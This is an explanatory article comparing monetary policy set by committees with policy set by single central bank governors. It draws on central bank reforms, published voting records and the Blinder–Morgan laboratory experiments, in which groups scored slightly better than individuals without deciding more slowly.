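# Monetary policy by committee or by a single governor, as evidence on committee decisions

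## What does a central bank decide, and who can decide it?

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and acts as banker to its commercial banks. Its best-known task is monetary policy, which in ordinary times means setting a short-term interest rate, called the policy rate, to steer inflation and employment. In the United States, the policy rate is a target range for the interest rate on overnight loans between banks. In the United Kingdom, it is Bank Rate, the interest rate that the Bank of England pays on money that commercial banks hold with it. Central banks usually move the policy rate in steps of 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

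Some countries have given one person the power to choose this number, but most now give it to a committee. Economists compare the two arrangements to learn whether a committee does the job better than one person, and under what conditions.

### How the rate reaches jobs and prices

When a central bank raises its rate, commercial banks pay more for short-term money and charge more for loans. Households put off buying houses and cars, firms put off investment, and sales weaken. Firms then hire fewer people, and wages and prices rise more slowly. A cut has the opposite effects. Because each step takes time, central bankers usually expect a change to take a year or two to have its full effect on inflation.

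The delay can be seen in the computer economy that students steered in *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008). The model has two equations, one for unemployment and one for inflation, with coefficients chosen to resemble the United States. Each period is one quarter. The economy starts in equilibrium, with unemployment at 5%, inflation at 2% and the policy rate at 7%. Suppose a player raises the rate to 8% and nothing else disturbs the economy. One quarter later, unemployment is 5.3% and inflation is still 2%. In the second quarter, inflation falls to 1.85%. By the third, unemployment has reached 5.6% and inflation has fallen to 1.7%. The lags are shorter than in real economies, but unemployment responds before inflation, as it usually does.

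Because of the delay, policymakers have to act on what they expect. In November 2026 the Bank of England's committee had seen little sign that higher energy prices were pushing up other prices or wages. It still raised Bank Rate to 4% because it judged that enough inflationary pressure was already "in the pipeline" (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Report*, 2026).

### Why timing is difficult

Policymakers know the economy only through statistics, which arrive late and which statisticians later revise. In October, Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), reported that the estimate of US growth in the first half of 2026 had risen from 1.8% to 2.4%, and added that reading the economy had not become any easier (Warsh 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*). Some of the quantities that matter most cannot be measured directly.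 For example, economists have to use a model to estimate potential output, which is roughly what an economy can produce without pushing up inflation. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2002) observe in *Committees versus individuals* that setting the rate would be close to mechanical if policymakers knew the economy's structure and the shocks hitting it, and had a clear objective.

Blinder and Morgan built this difficulty into their game. At a random point in the first ten quarters, a lasting shock pushes unemployment up or down by 0.3 percentage points. Random noise also moves it by up to 0.25 points in either direction every quarter. A player who sees unemployment at 5.2% cannot tell whether the figure reflects noise alone or a lasting shock that noise has partly hidden. A few more quarters of data would help, but the player has to wait for them. Blinder and Morgan measure the decision lag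 as the amount of new data a decision-maker sees between a change in the economy and the first response to it. They ignore clock time because, they argue, nobody cares how many hours a meeting lasts.

Waiting too long does little damage at first. In the game, a lasting shock that lowers unemployment by 0.3 points calls for a policy rate one point higher. If the player leaves the rate at 7% and there is no noise, inflation is still 2% in the quarter of the shock, but it reaches 2.5% in the fourth quarter and 3.6% in the eighth. By the eighth quarter, unemployment has dropped to 3.6% and a one-point rise in the rate is no longer enough. Inflation speeds up because, as it rises, borrowing at an unchanged rate becomes cheaper in real terms.

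Acting on a false alarm does the same damage in the opposite direction. If a player raises the rate by one point when no lasting shock has occurred, and never corrects the mistake, unemployment will be 6.4% and inflation 0.4% eight quarters later.

The two errors are equally bad in this game, but whether they are equally likely depends on how much of the news is noise, so a slow decider is not always a poor one. The economist William Brainard made a case for caution in 1967, using a simple model to show that uncertain policymakers should do less. Lombardelli and colleagues note that this result rests on quite restrictive assumptions, but that central bankers have absorbed it as a general rule.

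Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 show that policymakers can disagree about when to raise rates. On October 28, the Fed's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee, voted 10–2 to keep its rate at 3.75% to 4% and wait for more information. Gioino (2026) reported in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* that consumer prices had risen 3.7% in a year, and inflation had exceeded the Fed's 2% goal for close to six years. The two dissenters wanted to raise the rate by 25 basis points immediately. A week later, the Bank of England raised its rate, with UK inflation at 3.5%.

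### What counts as a good decision

To say that one decider did better than another, an economist needs a loss function, a formula that turns missed targets into a single number. Research papers usually square the misses, so that one large miss counts for more than several small ones. Blinder and Morgan wanted something that students could work out in their heads, and they turned the loss into a score for each quarter:

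score = 100 − 10 × |unemployment − 5| − 10 × |inflation − 2|

The vertical bars mean that a miss above the target lowers the score as much as an equal miss below it. If unemployment is 5.8% and inflation is 3%, the misses are 0.8 and 1.0, and the score is 100 − 8 − 10 = 82. The player who ignored the shock for eight quarters would score 70 in the last one.

A real central bank has a mandate from the legislature or the government, not a formula like this, and mandates differ in how much they leave the bank to decide. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%. Blinder (2005), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, reads such an instruction as an implicit loss function, which in principle leaves the bank with a technical job. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist, was vice chairman of the Fed in the 1990s, and much of the research on this subject starts from his work.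 The Fed's mandate includes both stable prices and maximum employment but doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other, so Fed policymakers can disagree about aims as well as facts. Central bankers call those who worry more about inflation hawks and those who worry more about unemployment doves.

Blinder (2007), in *On the Design of Monetary Policy Committees*, holds that nobody really knows the loss function or the true model of the economy. A stated target narrows disagreement over whether a decision was good but does not end it, particularly when inflation and employment call for different policies.

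### Who holds the power

The government can keep the decision for itself. Until May 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the British finance minister, set the country's interest rate alone. The government then gave that decision to a new committee at the Bank of England but continued to choose the inflation target, which was 2.5% at the time. Economists call this operational independence, because the central bank sets the rate without taking instructions but does so to meet a goal that elected politicians choose.

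In an independent central bank, the legal power to set the interest rate may belong to a single governor or jointly to the members of a monetary policy committee. A single governor may still have an advisory committee. New Zealand was Blinder's example of a single governor in 2005, but the governor there had a policy committee that took votes and kept minutes for internal use. Canada's governor also had a committee of advisers. Both were single-governor systems because the governor could legally go ahead even if every adviser objected.

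Blinder sorted such committees into types by how far members give up their own views for a common one.

- On an **individualistic** committee, members argue, vote for the rate they prefer and answer publicly for their own votes. The majority wins, and nobody expects unanimity. Blinder's example was the Bank of England, where about one decision in ten went through by 5–4.
- On a **genuinely collegial** committee, members may argue hard in private, but they then compromise on a decision that all of them stand behind in public. The example was the Governing Council of the European Central Bank.
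- On an **autocratically collegial** committee, the chair more or less dictates the consensus. The example was the Fed under Alan Greenspan, its chair from 1987 to 2006. Other members could in practice only choose whether to go on record for or against the chair's proposal.

The last type of committee is close to a single governor, but its members can still legally outvote the chair. Even Greenspan sometimes changed a proposal slightly to keep the support of wavering members.

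Several of these examples have changed since. New Zealand changed category in 2019, when a committee took over the governor's legal power to set the rate. The Fed has become less autocratic. Blinder already doubted in 2007 that the label fitted Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, and the record of dissents, the recorded votes against a committee's decision, also supports this. Blinder counted seven dissents in the 51 meetings from 2000 to 2005, while three meetings in 2026 produced nine. Four came in April, the most at one meeting since October 1992, although three of those dissenters objected to a hint of future cuts and not to the rate itself (Daily Herald, *Federal Reserve keeps key rate unchanged even as four officials dissent*, 2026). Three more followed in July, after what Warsh called "a real family fight" (Washington Examiner, *Fed holds rates steady, with three officials dissenting*).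 The two in October came from a Washington governor and the president of a regional reserve bank, a pairing that had not dissented on the same side since 1992.

A chair can still prevail when dissent grows. In December 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair, pushed through a rate cut although some members voted against it and a larger group of regional presidents, who had no vote that year, also opposed it, according to Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025). The Fed now seems to fall between the collegial and individualistic types, with a chair who still usually gets the decision he wants.

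The Bank of England has become more individualistic. Its minutes now give each member a paragraph for their own views, a change its governor presented in November 2025 (Bailey, 2025, *Monetary Policy Press Conference*). The European Central Bank is harder to classify from outside because it does not publish how its members vote.

### What economists can compare, and what they cannot

Central banks are unusually useful for studying committees because they leave a record that few company boards or cabinets match. They decide often: monthly at Bank Indonesia, eight times in 2026 at the Fed, and quarterly at the Swiss National Bank. The decision is a number, so an observer can measure how far apart two members are. The best-documented banks publish each member's vote by name. The banks also set policy to meet a stated target.

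Published votes show outsiders how far committee members disagree. In November 2025 the Bank of England's committee voted 5–4 to hold the rate at 4% rather than cut it (Bank of England, *Bank Rate maintained at 4%*, 2025). A year later it voted 8–1 to raise the rate by 25 basis points, having earlier voted 6–3 against a rise (Popowicz, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, 2026). The dissenter wanted a rise of 50 basis points, so all nine members agreed on the direction. However, research that relies on votes draws on only a handful of banks, because few publish them. Blinder cites a 2004 survey that found 79 monetary policy committees, of which 36 took formal votes and six published the results.

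Comparing a committee with a single governor is much harder than comparing members with one another, because nobody can observe what one would have decided in the other's place, with the same data on the same day. Published votes show which rate each member preferred, but they don't reliably show what that member would have chosen alone. Members vote after hearing their colleagues, and they know that one vote seldom settles the matter. Someone who votes for a cut on a committee of nine might hesitate if the whole decision were theirs.

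Comparisons between countries also reflect other differences, including the shocks they face and how often their central banks set rates. The Fed plans seven rate decisions in 2027 and expects six in 2028. Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, warns that longer gaps between decisions raise the risk of falling behind events. A single governor who decided six times a year would run the same risk, so a late response is not by itself evidence against committees.

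Comparing one country before and after a reform presents a different problem, because reforms tend to change several things at once. Britain moved monetary policy decisions from a single politician to a committee at the central bank, so any later improvement could be partly due to the use of a committee or to the removal of politicians. It may also be unclear whether a committee or an individual makes a country's decisions. The Fed under Greenspan was formally a committee that decided by majority vote, but a study that classed it that way would have attributed to a group decisions that were largely one person's.

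These obstacles led Blinder and Morgan to run laboratory experiments, in which the same people can steer the same model economy first alone and then together, and be scored by an agreed measure. Lombardelli and colleagues, who later ran their own experiment, accept that a game simple enough to allow this control cannot reproduce the complexity of real policymaking.

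## Why did central banks replace single governors with committees?

Most central banks already had a committee when Blinder and Morgan first tested committees in the laboratory. Reformers expected a committee to pool several experts' knowledge. They also wanted protection against a bad governor, and many were reluctant to give one unelected person the power of an independent central bank. Some countries probably copied an arrangement that had become normal elsewhere.

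### How many central banks use a committee?

The 79 committees that Blinder cites come from a late-1998 survey in which Maxwell Fry and colleagues asked central banks who decided on changes to their main monetary policy instrument. According to the Bank of England's *Launch of New Book on Monetary Policy Frameworks* (2000), only nine other banks left the decision to an individual. Of the committees, 43 decided by consensus and the rest had a voting procedure.

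These answers show that committees were common by the end of the 1990s, but not how many had replaced a single governor. The banks also described their own practice, so a bank whose governor consulted colleagues and then made the decision could report a decision by consensus. The figure may therefore include some committees that only gave advice.

In 2008, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) looked at who had legal authority over monetary policy in 47 central banks. *Decision-making structures* reports that a board set policy in 62% of them and the governor alone in 15%. The other 23% were national central banks in the euro area, which do not set their own rates. Without them, the share with a board is about 80%, compared with 90% in the 1998 survey. The BIS had a smaller sample and relied on central bank laws, so the lower share does not mean that countries were going back to single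 governors.

*Central Bank Legal Frameworks in the Aftermath of the Global Financial Crisis* (Khan, 2017) examines laws that International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff gathered from 142 countries and monetary unions, mostly as they stood in 2014 and 2015. Most of these laws gave monetary policy decisions to a board or a monetary policy committee. Khan lists only five countries whose laws gave them to the governor: Argentina, Hungary, Papua New Guinea, New Zealand and Vietnam. Thirteen other laws gave them to the central bank without specifying who within it should decide.

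In many countries the central bank's governing board sets the interest rate, so a bank without a monetary policy committee may still decide as a group. *Roughly 40% of central banks lack a monetary policy committee*, published by the trade publication Central Banking, reports that 25 jurisdictions, or 38.5% of those in a 2026 survey, had no such committee, but 95.4% had a governing board. In the BIS data, 83% of the boards responsible for monetary policy had other duties as well. When Central Banking asked 34 central banks who had the final authority, 24 named a board or committee and nine belonged to the euro area, so at most one could have left the decision to a single governor.

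Counting committees by name can also overstate how many set policy. The Banque de France kept a Monetary Policy Council for years after the European Central Bank had taken over its interest rate decisions. Khan reports that the council's job was to examine monetary trends and the implications of policy set for the euro area. France had dissolved it by 2014.

### The main reforms

The table lists some of the best-known changes since 1997, with the other changes that each country made at about the same time.

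| Country | Committee's first year | Who decided before | Who decided afterwards | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1997 | Chancellor of the Exchequer | Nine-member committee | The central bank gained operational independence |
| Sweden | 1999 | Governor | Six-member Executive Board | The central bank gained legal protection from government instructions |
| Israel | 2011 | Governor | Six-member Monetary Committee | Price stability became the main legal goal, and the bank gained formal autonomy |
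| India | 2016 | Governor | Six-member committee | Parliament put inflation targeting into law |
| New Zealand | 2019 | Governor | Seven-member committee | Parliament added employment to the bank's goals |
| Australia | 2025 | Reserve Bank Board | Nine-member Monetary Policy Board | A separate board took over the bank's governance |

Only four of the six, all but Britain and Australia, replaced a governor.

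Mervyn King, an original member of the British committee and later governor, argued that economists do not know exactly how monetary policy works and the economy keeps changing, so it is best to use the accumulated wisdom of several experts. He called the committee "an institutional response to that ignorance", in a passage that opens Gai (2023), *The Governance of Monetary Policy*.

In New Zealand, the argument for a committee concerned future governors. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson reviewed the country's monetary policy for its government in 2001, when the governor alone still set it. He warned that future governors "may not be of the same standing". One might discourage open discussion inside the bank, or lose confidence under pressure and let policy go wrong. New Zealand kept the single-governor system for another 18 years.

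Israel's old system was close to a pure single-governor model. A 1954 law required the governor to consult an advisory committee of up to 11 people, but the governor could ignore its advice and sometimes decided before consulting it. In *Collective versus Individual Decisionmaking* (2016), Ruge-Murcia and Riboni write that the governor also appointed the committee's members, which would have made it a weak check, but Khan describes them as government appointees.

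The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law creating the committee in March 2010, but the committee did not make its first interest rate decision until October 2011. It has three members from the bank, including the governor, and three from outside the bank's staff and management. A majority decides, and the governor has a second vote in a tie. According to the Bank of Israel's English text of the law (2010), the government chooses the outside members, and at least two of them must have a higher degree in economics or business. By the end of 2015, at least one member had dissented at 16 of 51 meetings, and the governor had needed the second vote at one meeting in May 2013.

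Australia already had a board with the legal power to set rates, but many of its members were not experts in monetary policy. In a background report for the official review of the Reserve Bank, Gai criticised a habit of appointing "captains of society" with little regard for their knowledge of macroeconomics. Insiders and the Treasury's representative held the balance of power, and part-time members had little opportunity to challenge them. In March 2025 a specialist board took over setting interest rates. The reform was based on the view that a committee needs members who can question the staff's advice. Counting committees does not show whether their members can do so.

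### The Canadian exception

No law creates Canada's monetary policy committee. The Bank of Canada's statute dates from the 1930s, and the governor remains formally responsible for monetary policy, but in practice a Governing Council decides by consensus. According to the BIS, the governor has undertaken, under a resolution of the bank's directors, to accept the council's collective decision, so the decision is effectively the council's. Malaysia and South Africa also had important monetary policy committees that their laws did not require.

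Canada therefore belongs with the single governors if countries are classed by who holds the legal power, but with the committees if they are classed by how the central bank actually decides. Canada is not among the five countries that Khan lists as giving the decision to the governor.

Two possible reasons for having a committee are to hear several expert views before deciding and to protect against a bad governor. Canada's informal council can provide the expert views, but it offers much less protection because the governor still holds legal responsibility and an undertaking is easier to abandon than a statutory arrangement.

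### Why advisers might not be enough

Most economists explain the move to committees by pooling, the gain a group makes when its members learn from one another's information and judgments. People interpret the same data differently, and discussion can bring more of those interpretations into the decision. But a governor can also get this benefit from advisers, so pooling alone would not require giving anyone else a vote.

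Claussen, Matsen and colleagues (2011), in *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance*, build their theory on this objection. They distinguish pooling by talking, which happens during the discussion, from pooling by voting, in which members combine the opinions they still hold afterwards. If all members wanted the same outcome, shared all their information and gave each other's views the weight they deserved, the discussion would end in agreement and the vote would add nothing.

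Committee members often disagree, however. Between June 1997 and May 2010, at least one member dissented at 93 of the Bank of England's 157 meetings. There were dissents at 97 of 201 meetings at the Bank of Japan and 33 of 98 at Sweden's central bank. Claussen and colleagues suggest that policymakers are overconfident and give too much weight to their own judgment.

Their loss function squares the gap between the chosen rate, r, and the best possible rate, r*:

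loss = (r − r*)²

Overconfidence increases this loss. For example, suppose a governor and the staff have separate, equally reliable estimates of the best rate, with independent errors that each have a variance of 1. If the governor gives a weight w to their own estimate and 1 − w to the staff's, the expected loss is w² + (1 − w)².

A governor who ignores the staff's estimate has an expected loss of 1. Giving that estimate the same weight as their own reduces the expected loss to 0.5, the lowest possible. An overconfident governor who puts 80% of the weight on their own estimate has an expected loss of 0.68, and so misses more than a third of the possible gain from the advice.

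More advice will not fully solve the problem of an overconfident governor, who will discount that advice too. Committee members with votes can reject an extreme proposal, and a chair who expects this will propose something more moderate. In the model by Claussen and colleagues, this works even when every member is as overconfident as the chair. They therefore see a committee mainly as insurance against extreme decisions by one person.

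The theory explains why advice and votes are different, but Claussen and colleagues knew of no study that had directly tested central bankers for overconfidence. They cite indirect evidence from research on other professions and from a survey in which members of the Swedish board said their colleagues had little influence on their judgments. Members may also disagree because they weigh inflation against unemployment differently, a possibility the model rules out by assumption.

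The theory also does not show what legislators intended. A voting committee may restrain an overconfident chair even if its creators had a different purpose.

### Insurance, legitimacy and imitation

There is better historical evidence that reformers worried about bad governors in general. Gai describes the reasoning behind the change as risk management and, like Svensson, stresses how much governors differ. He gives an example from before committees replaced single governors: the mental breakdown of Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England, during the 1931 sterling crisis contributed to the bank's indecision.

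A committee that can stop a poor governor can also hold back an exceptionally good one. Lawmakers could still reasonably prefer a committee, even if committees did no better on average, because a committee's results vary less. Very large errors in monetary policy do far more damage than small ones.

The BIS explains the change in terms of legitimacy. A central bank that only carried out the government's instructions could have a single chief executive, like a government department. An independent bank has to interpret its goals and decide how to trade one off against another, and people are reluctant to give that much state power to one person. They may also trust a group more to understand the interests of society as a whole.

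The BIS figures fit this account. Among banks that could choose their own goals or targets, those with boards made up 45% of the full sample and those with single governors made up 6%. The gap was narrower among banks that could choose only how to pursue a target, with boards at 17% of the full sample and single governors at 6%. The one bank with little autonomy had a single governor. The pattern is suggestive, though each 6% represents only about three central banks.

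Governors had sole authority over managing the bank in 51% of cases, and boards in only 43%. If lawmakers had believed that groups were better at every kind of decision, one would expect more boards to have had this authority. Lawmakers may have thought that public legitimacy matters more for interest rates than for staffing and budgets. They may also have thought that pooling judgments is more useful for interest rates because the right answer is so uncertain.

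It is harder to prove that countries copied one another, although reformers certainly studied other countries. For the Australian review, Gai compared seven of them in search of good practice but concluded that there was no right formula. While New Zealand was preparing its reform, the blog post *Some (Chilean) perspectives on monetary policy decisionmaking and communications* (2018), on Croaking Cassandra, urged the Treasury and its expert panel to read a new comparison of 15 inflation-targeting central banks.

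The committees also resemble one another. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni note that Israel's committee combines insiders and outsiders, like Britain's, and gives the governor a deciding vote, like Sweden's. Israeli lawmakers may have borrowed both features or arrived at them independently because they faced the same problems.

### What popularity can and cannot prove

Lombardelli and colleagues took the survey's 79 committees as a sign that people accepted "by weight of numbers" that committees set interest rates better, and then tested the idea. It was worth testing because the adoption of committees shows what legislators and central bankers believed, or at least found acceptable. Adoption would be stronger evidence that committees set rates better if those legislators and central bankers had first compared the results of committees and governors, but they had little research to consult. The Bank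 of England's summary of the 1998 survey acknowledged that economists had provided little guidance on the merits of committees and individuals.

The argument is weaker still if many countries adopted committees because respected central banks had them. The 79 committees would then represent fewer than 79 separate judgments, since ten countries that copied Britain would add little evidence beyond Britain's own choice.

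It is hard to tell whether adopting committees improved monetary policy, because so much else changed in the same years. During the 1990s, the share of countries in the survey with an inflation target rose from 5% to 58%. According to the OECD, the spread of inflation targeting also helped make a common model of central banking an international standard. By the end of the decade, inflation had reached a 25-year low in many countries, including rich countries with different kinds of target, so a country that created a committee in the 1990s would probably have seen inflation fall anyway.

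Central banks have also become considerably more independent in almost every country, according to Eijffinger and de Haan in *Central bank independence*. They report that reforms after 2016 strengthened independence in 35 cases and weakened it in seven. But measures of independence can overlap with the design of committees. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, an IMF paper, includes the composition of the central bank's board in its index, so a country can move up the index by changing who sits on its board. A study that used the index to control for independence would therefore remove part of the committee's effect.

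Committees and independence do not always go together, so researchers have some room to separate their effects. In 2025, 13 of 49 monetary policy committees had a government representative, according to Central Banking's *Quarter of central banks have government reps on MPC*. Comparing these committees with the others could show how much independence from the government matters, if the countries were otherwise similar.

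Israel offers a cleaner comparison than most, even though the law that created its committee also changed the bank's goals and autonomy. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni argue that these other changes mostly wrote existing practice into law. They use the economist Alex Cukierman's ratings of central banks, which run from 0 to 1. The priority given to price stability scored 0.4 under the old law, but in practice it had reached 0.9 by 2003. The bank's independence scored 0.46 in law, while in practice it had risen from 0.13 before 1985 to 0.64. Stanley Fischer was governor both before and after the reform, so a change of governor cannot explain a change in policy at that point. However, the ratings stop eight years before the committee's first decision, and the economy also changed.

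## Are groups slower or less accurate than individuals in the laboratory?

Alan Blinder left the Fed with the impression that committees "tend to be inertial". Members have to combine different preferences and often compromise on hard questions. Most people would agree that groups decide slowly, and Blinder and Morgan (2000) expected their experiments at Princeton University, reported in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, to confirm it. They were less sure whether groups would make better or worse decisions.

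Groups of five students needed no more data than the same students did when playing alone, and the groups scored about 3.5% higher. These results surprised the researchers.

Blinder and Morgan ran two experiments, each with 20 sessions of five students. In every session the students played a game alone, then together, and kept alternating. Because the same people played both ways, differences in ability cannot explain the gap between group and individual results. One experiment used a game with no economic content, and the other used the interest-rate game described earlier, which Blinder and Morgan later ran at Berkeley.

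### The urn game

In the urn game, a computer simulates an urn that starts with equal numbers of blue and red balls. At some point the mix shifts to 70% of one colour and 30% of the other. Players know that the shift will come just before one of the first ten draws, with equal probability, but they do not know which draw or which colour. They draw one ball at a time and stop when they are ready to name the new majority colour. The score for a round is:

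score = 40 + 60 (if the guess is correct) − lag

The lag is the number of draws between the shift and the guess. Players lose one point for each draw they guess too early or too late.

Suppose the mix shifts to 70% blue at the fifth draw and the player guesses blue after the twelfth. The lag is 7 and the score is 40 + 60 − 7 = 93. A guess of red would have scored 33. Once the shift has happened, each extra draw lowers the score by one point and a correct answer adds 60, so another draw is worthwhile if it raises the chance of being right by more than about 1.7 percentage points.

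For a player who knew that the shift had already happened, blue would have an 84% chance of being the right answer if it led red by two balls, and a 93% chance if it led by three. But players do not know when the shift happens, and draws from the old 50–50 mix can give the wrong colour a lead.

Each session had 90 rounds. The students played 10 alone, 30 together, 10 alone, 30 together and 10 alone. For the group rounds, they gathered around one computer and talked as much as they liked, and each received the group's score.

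Groups averaged 86.8 points and individuals 83.7. Groups named the right colour 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals. The average lag was 6.60 draws for groups and 6.40 for individuals, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A correct answer earned 60 points, so the groups' extra five percentage points of accuracy account for 3.0 of the 3.1-point gap in average scores.

Blinder and Morgan calculated that a perfect strategy could average at most 89.25 points. Individuals fell 5.6 points short of that maximum and groups 2.5 points short, so playing together cut the shortfall by more than half.

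In seven of the 20 sessions, the group's speed differed significantly from its members' average speed, with three groups faster and four slower. A particular committee may therefore be noticeably slower than its members would be alone, even if committees in general are not.

### The interest-rate game

For the interest-rate game, Blinder and Morgan recruited students who had taken at least one course in macroeconomics. In the equations below, U is unemployment, π is inflation and i is the policy rate, all in per cent, and t is the quarter:

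Uₜ − 5 = 0.6(Uₜ₋₁ − 5) + 0.3(iₜ₋₁ − πₜ₋₁ − 5) − Gₜ + eₜ

πₜ = 0.4πₜ₋₁ + 0.3πₜ₋₂ + 0.2πₜ₋₃ + 0.1πₜ₋₄ − 0.5(Uₜ₋₁ − 5) + wₜ

In the first equation, unemployment rises when the real interest rate (the policy rate minus inflation) is above 5%. In the second, inflation depends on its own past values and rises when unemployment is below 5%. G is the lasting shock, which starts at zero and moves to +0.3 or −0.3, and e and w are random noise.

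The students never saw these equations. They knew only that a higher rate lowers inflation and raises unemployment after a delay, and that a shock would come in the first ten quarters. Each quarter they saw the latest unemployment and inflation figures and chose a whole-number interest rate for the next one. Each game lasted 20 quarters, and the game's score was the average of its quarterly scores.

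Suppose G rises to 0.3 in quarter 6 and there is no noise. Unemployment falls to 4.7% in that quarter and 4.5% in the next. The player sees both figures and raises the rate from 7% to 9% for quarter 8, two quarters after G rose. Unemployment reaches its low of 4.4% in quarter 8, and inflation peaks at 2.5% in quarter 9. By quarter 11 unemployment has climbed to 5.2%, so the player cuts the rate to 8% for quarter 12 and leaves it there. This player would score about 95, compared with about 72 for one who never changed the rate.

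In trial runs, students changed the rate almost every quarter, which made it impossible to tell when they had responded to the shock. Blinder and Morgan therefore deducted 10 points for each change. Averaged over 20 quarters, each deduction lowered the score for the game by only half a point, but it stopped most of the needless changes.

In each session of 40 games, participants alternated between playing ten games alone and ten as a group. The sessions produced 2,000 individual games and 400 group games. The table gives the main results of both experiments.

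| | Urn game: groups | Urn game: individuals | Interest-rate game: groups | Interest-rate game: individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 86.8 | 83.7 | 88.3 | 85.3 |
| Wrong colour, or first rate change in the wrong direction | 10.7% | 15.7% | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| Average lag | 6.60 draws | 6.40 draws | 2.30 quarters | 2.45 quarters |

Groups moved slightly sooner than individuals in the interest-rate game, but again the difference could easily be chance. When Blinder and Morgan reanalysed the Princeton games in 2008, allowing for the same people playing all the games in a session, the groups' lead of 0.15 quarters had a standard error of 0.21. Groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 quarters faster to 0.3 quarters slower, which rules out a long delay. The three-point gap in scores was more than five times its standard error.

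Groups were also more consistent. The standard deviation of their scores was 4.7 points, compared with 10.1 for individuals, and their lags varied less too. This supports the case for committees as insurance.

Acting too soon was a common mistake. In about 15% of all games, the first rate change came before the shock. A player who moves that early can get the direction right only by luck, so these early changes probably account for about half of the wrong first moves.

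In the average interest-rate game, individuals fell 14.7 points short of a perfect score and groups fell 11.7 points short. The groups' shortfall was about a fifth smaller, though Blinder later described them as doing "modestly better".

Blinder and Morgan were "stunned" that groups did better than individuals by nearly the same percentage in both games, 3.7% in the urn game and 3.5% in the interest-rate game. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentages depend on how they scaled the scores. Without the 40 free points in the urn game, the same 3.1-point gap would have been 7.1%. The finding that groups made fewer errors in two such different games, without needing more data, is more convincing.

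### Majority rule and unanimity

Each group of five students played one block of games by majority rule and another in which all five had to agree. Half the groups began with majority rule and the rest with unanimity. Blinder and Morgan expected unanimity to slow the groups down.

Whether groups decided by majority rule or unanimity made almost no difference. In the urn game, groups were right 89.2% of the time under majority rule and 89.5% under unanimity. They were slightly faster under unanimity, with a lag of 6.34 draws compared with 6.85. In the interest-rate game, they were slightly slower under unanimity, with a lag of 2.4 quarters compared with 2.2, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. Their scores in that game were 88.0 under majority rule and 88.6 under unanimity.

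Once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along immediately, and one group agreed unanimously to decide by majority vote. An observer who had missed the instructions would therefore have found it hard to tell whether a group was using majority rule or unanimity.

The students thus rarely tested the unanimity rule. A veto matters only if someone is prepared to use it, and these students had little reason to hold out. They had the same goal, usually did not know one another, and lost at most a few points by giving way. A member of a real committee who has defended a position in speeches for years may be much less willing to do so.

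The order of the rules seemed to matter in the urn game. In the second block of group rounds, groups that had started with unanimity averaged 88.7, while groups that had started with majority rule averaged 85.2. Blinder and Morgan could not explain this difference and suspected it was a fluke. The order made no difference in the interest-rate game, which supports their view. Men playing alone also outscored women by 2.1% in the urn game but did not do significantly better in the interest-rate game. Running two experiments helped to separate accidents like these from the main findings, which appeared in both.

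### How groups can be slow without a longer lag

Blinder and Morgan measured the lag by how much data the students saw before deciding. They did not time the students, but they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. Their finding that groups do not wait for more data than individuals is therefore compatible with long discussions.

Measuring speed by the amount of data used, rather than by minutes, makes sense for an ordinary interest-rate decision. A central bank that decides eight times a year can let its committee talk for two days without missing any important statistics. Minutes matter more in a financial panic, when the bank may need to act before markets open. A single governor can then decide at once, while a committee has to assemble and agree. The laboratory experiment did not include the time needed to assemble, because the five students were already sitting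 around the same computer.

The rules of the game also prevented disagreement from adding to the lag directly. The experimenter waited until enough students had agreed on an instruction, so they could argue for ten minutes without a new quarter beginning. If a real committee cannot agree, the policy rate stays where it is while the economy keeps moving, so disagreement could delay a rate change by a quarter or more.

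Puca, Saral and Sepe (2022), in *The Value of Consensus*, studied the effect of charging groups for discussion. They showed groups of five people two boxes, one with seven blue balls and three red and the other with the colours reversed, and asked which matched a hidden third box. Each member drew a ball from the hidden box and could then discuss the answer in an online chat before voting. The chat was free for some groups, while others paid by the second, at up to 60 units a minute for each member. A correct answer earned each member 100 units.

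When chat was free, groups did about equally well under majority rule and under a rule that required all five members to agree on either answer. When groups had to pay to chat, those under majority rule talked less often. Under the unanimity rule, all but one of 640 groups still chose to talk, and these groups made the best decisions. Groups made the worst decisions under a third rule, in which the blue box was chosen unless all five members voted for red.

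This suggests that Blinder and Morgan might have found a larger difference between voting rules if they had charged for time. However, Puca and colleagues also changed who controlled the conversation. Under unanimity, one member could start the chat and all five had to agree to end it, while majority rule required three members to start or end it. These arrangements may explain the better decisions as much as the voting rule does. The discussions also averaged only 16 seconds, so the experiment cannot show how a committee would behave over a two-day meeting.

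### How much of the gap is practice?

In the interest-rate game, the students always played their first ten games alone and their last ten in groups, which gave groups an advantage in experience. The students' individual scores rose by 3.2% between their first block alone (games 1–10) and their second (games 21–30), with their first group games in between.

That increase implies that individuals averaged about 84.0 in the first block and 86.6 in the second. Groups averaged 88.3, only 1.7 points above the second figure, so a little over half of the original three-point gap remains when groups are compared with experienced individuals. The comparison is fair with respect to practice because the group games (11–20 and 31–40) came, on average, at the same stage of the session as the second individual block (games 21–30).

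Blinder and Morgan did not test this narrower gap. If its standard error is about the same as the full gap's in their 2008 analysis, the narrower gap is roughly three times that, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

The urn game gave similar results. Scores improved over the first 10 to 12 rounds and then levelled off. When Blinder and Morgan dropped the first ten rounds of each type of play, the groups' advantage in score fell from 3.7% to 2.3%, and their lead in accuracy fell from 5.0 percentage points to 2.9. Groups also became very slightly faster than individuals, with a lag of 6.89 draws compared with 6.99.

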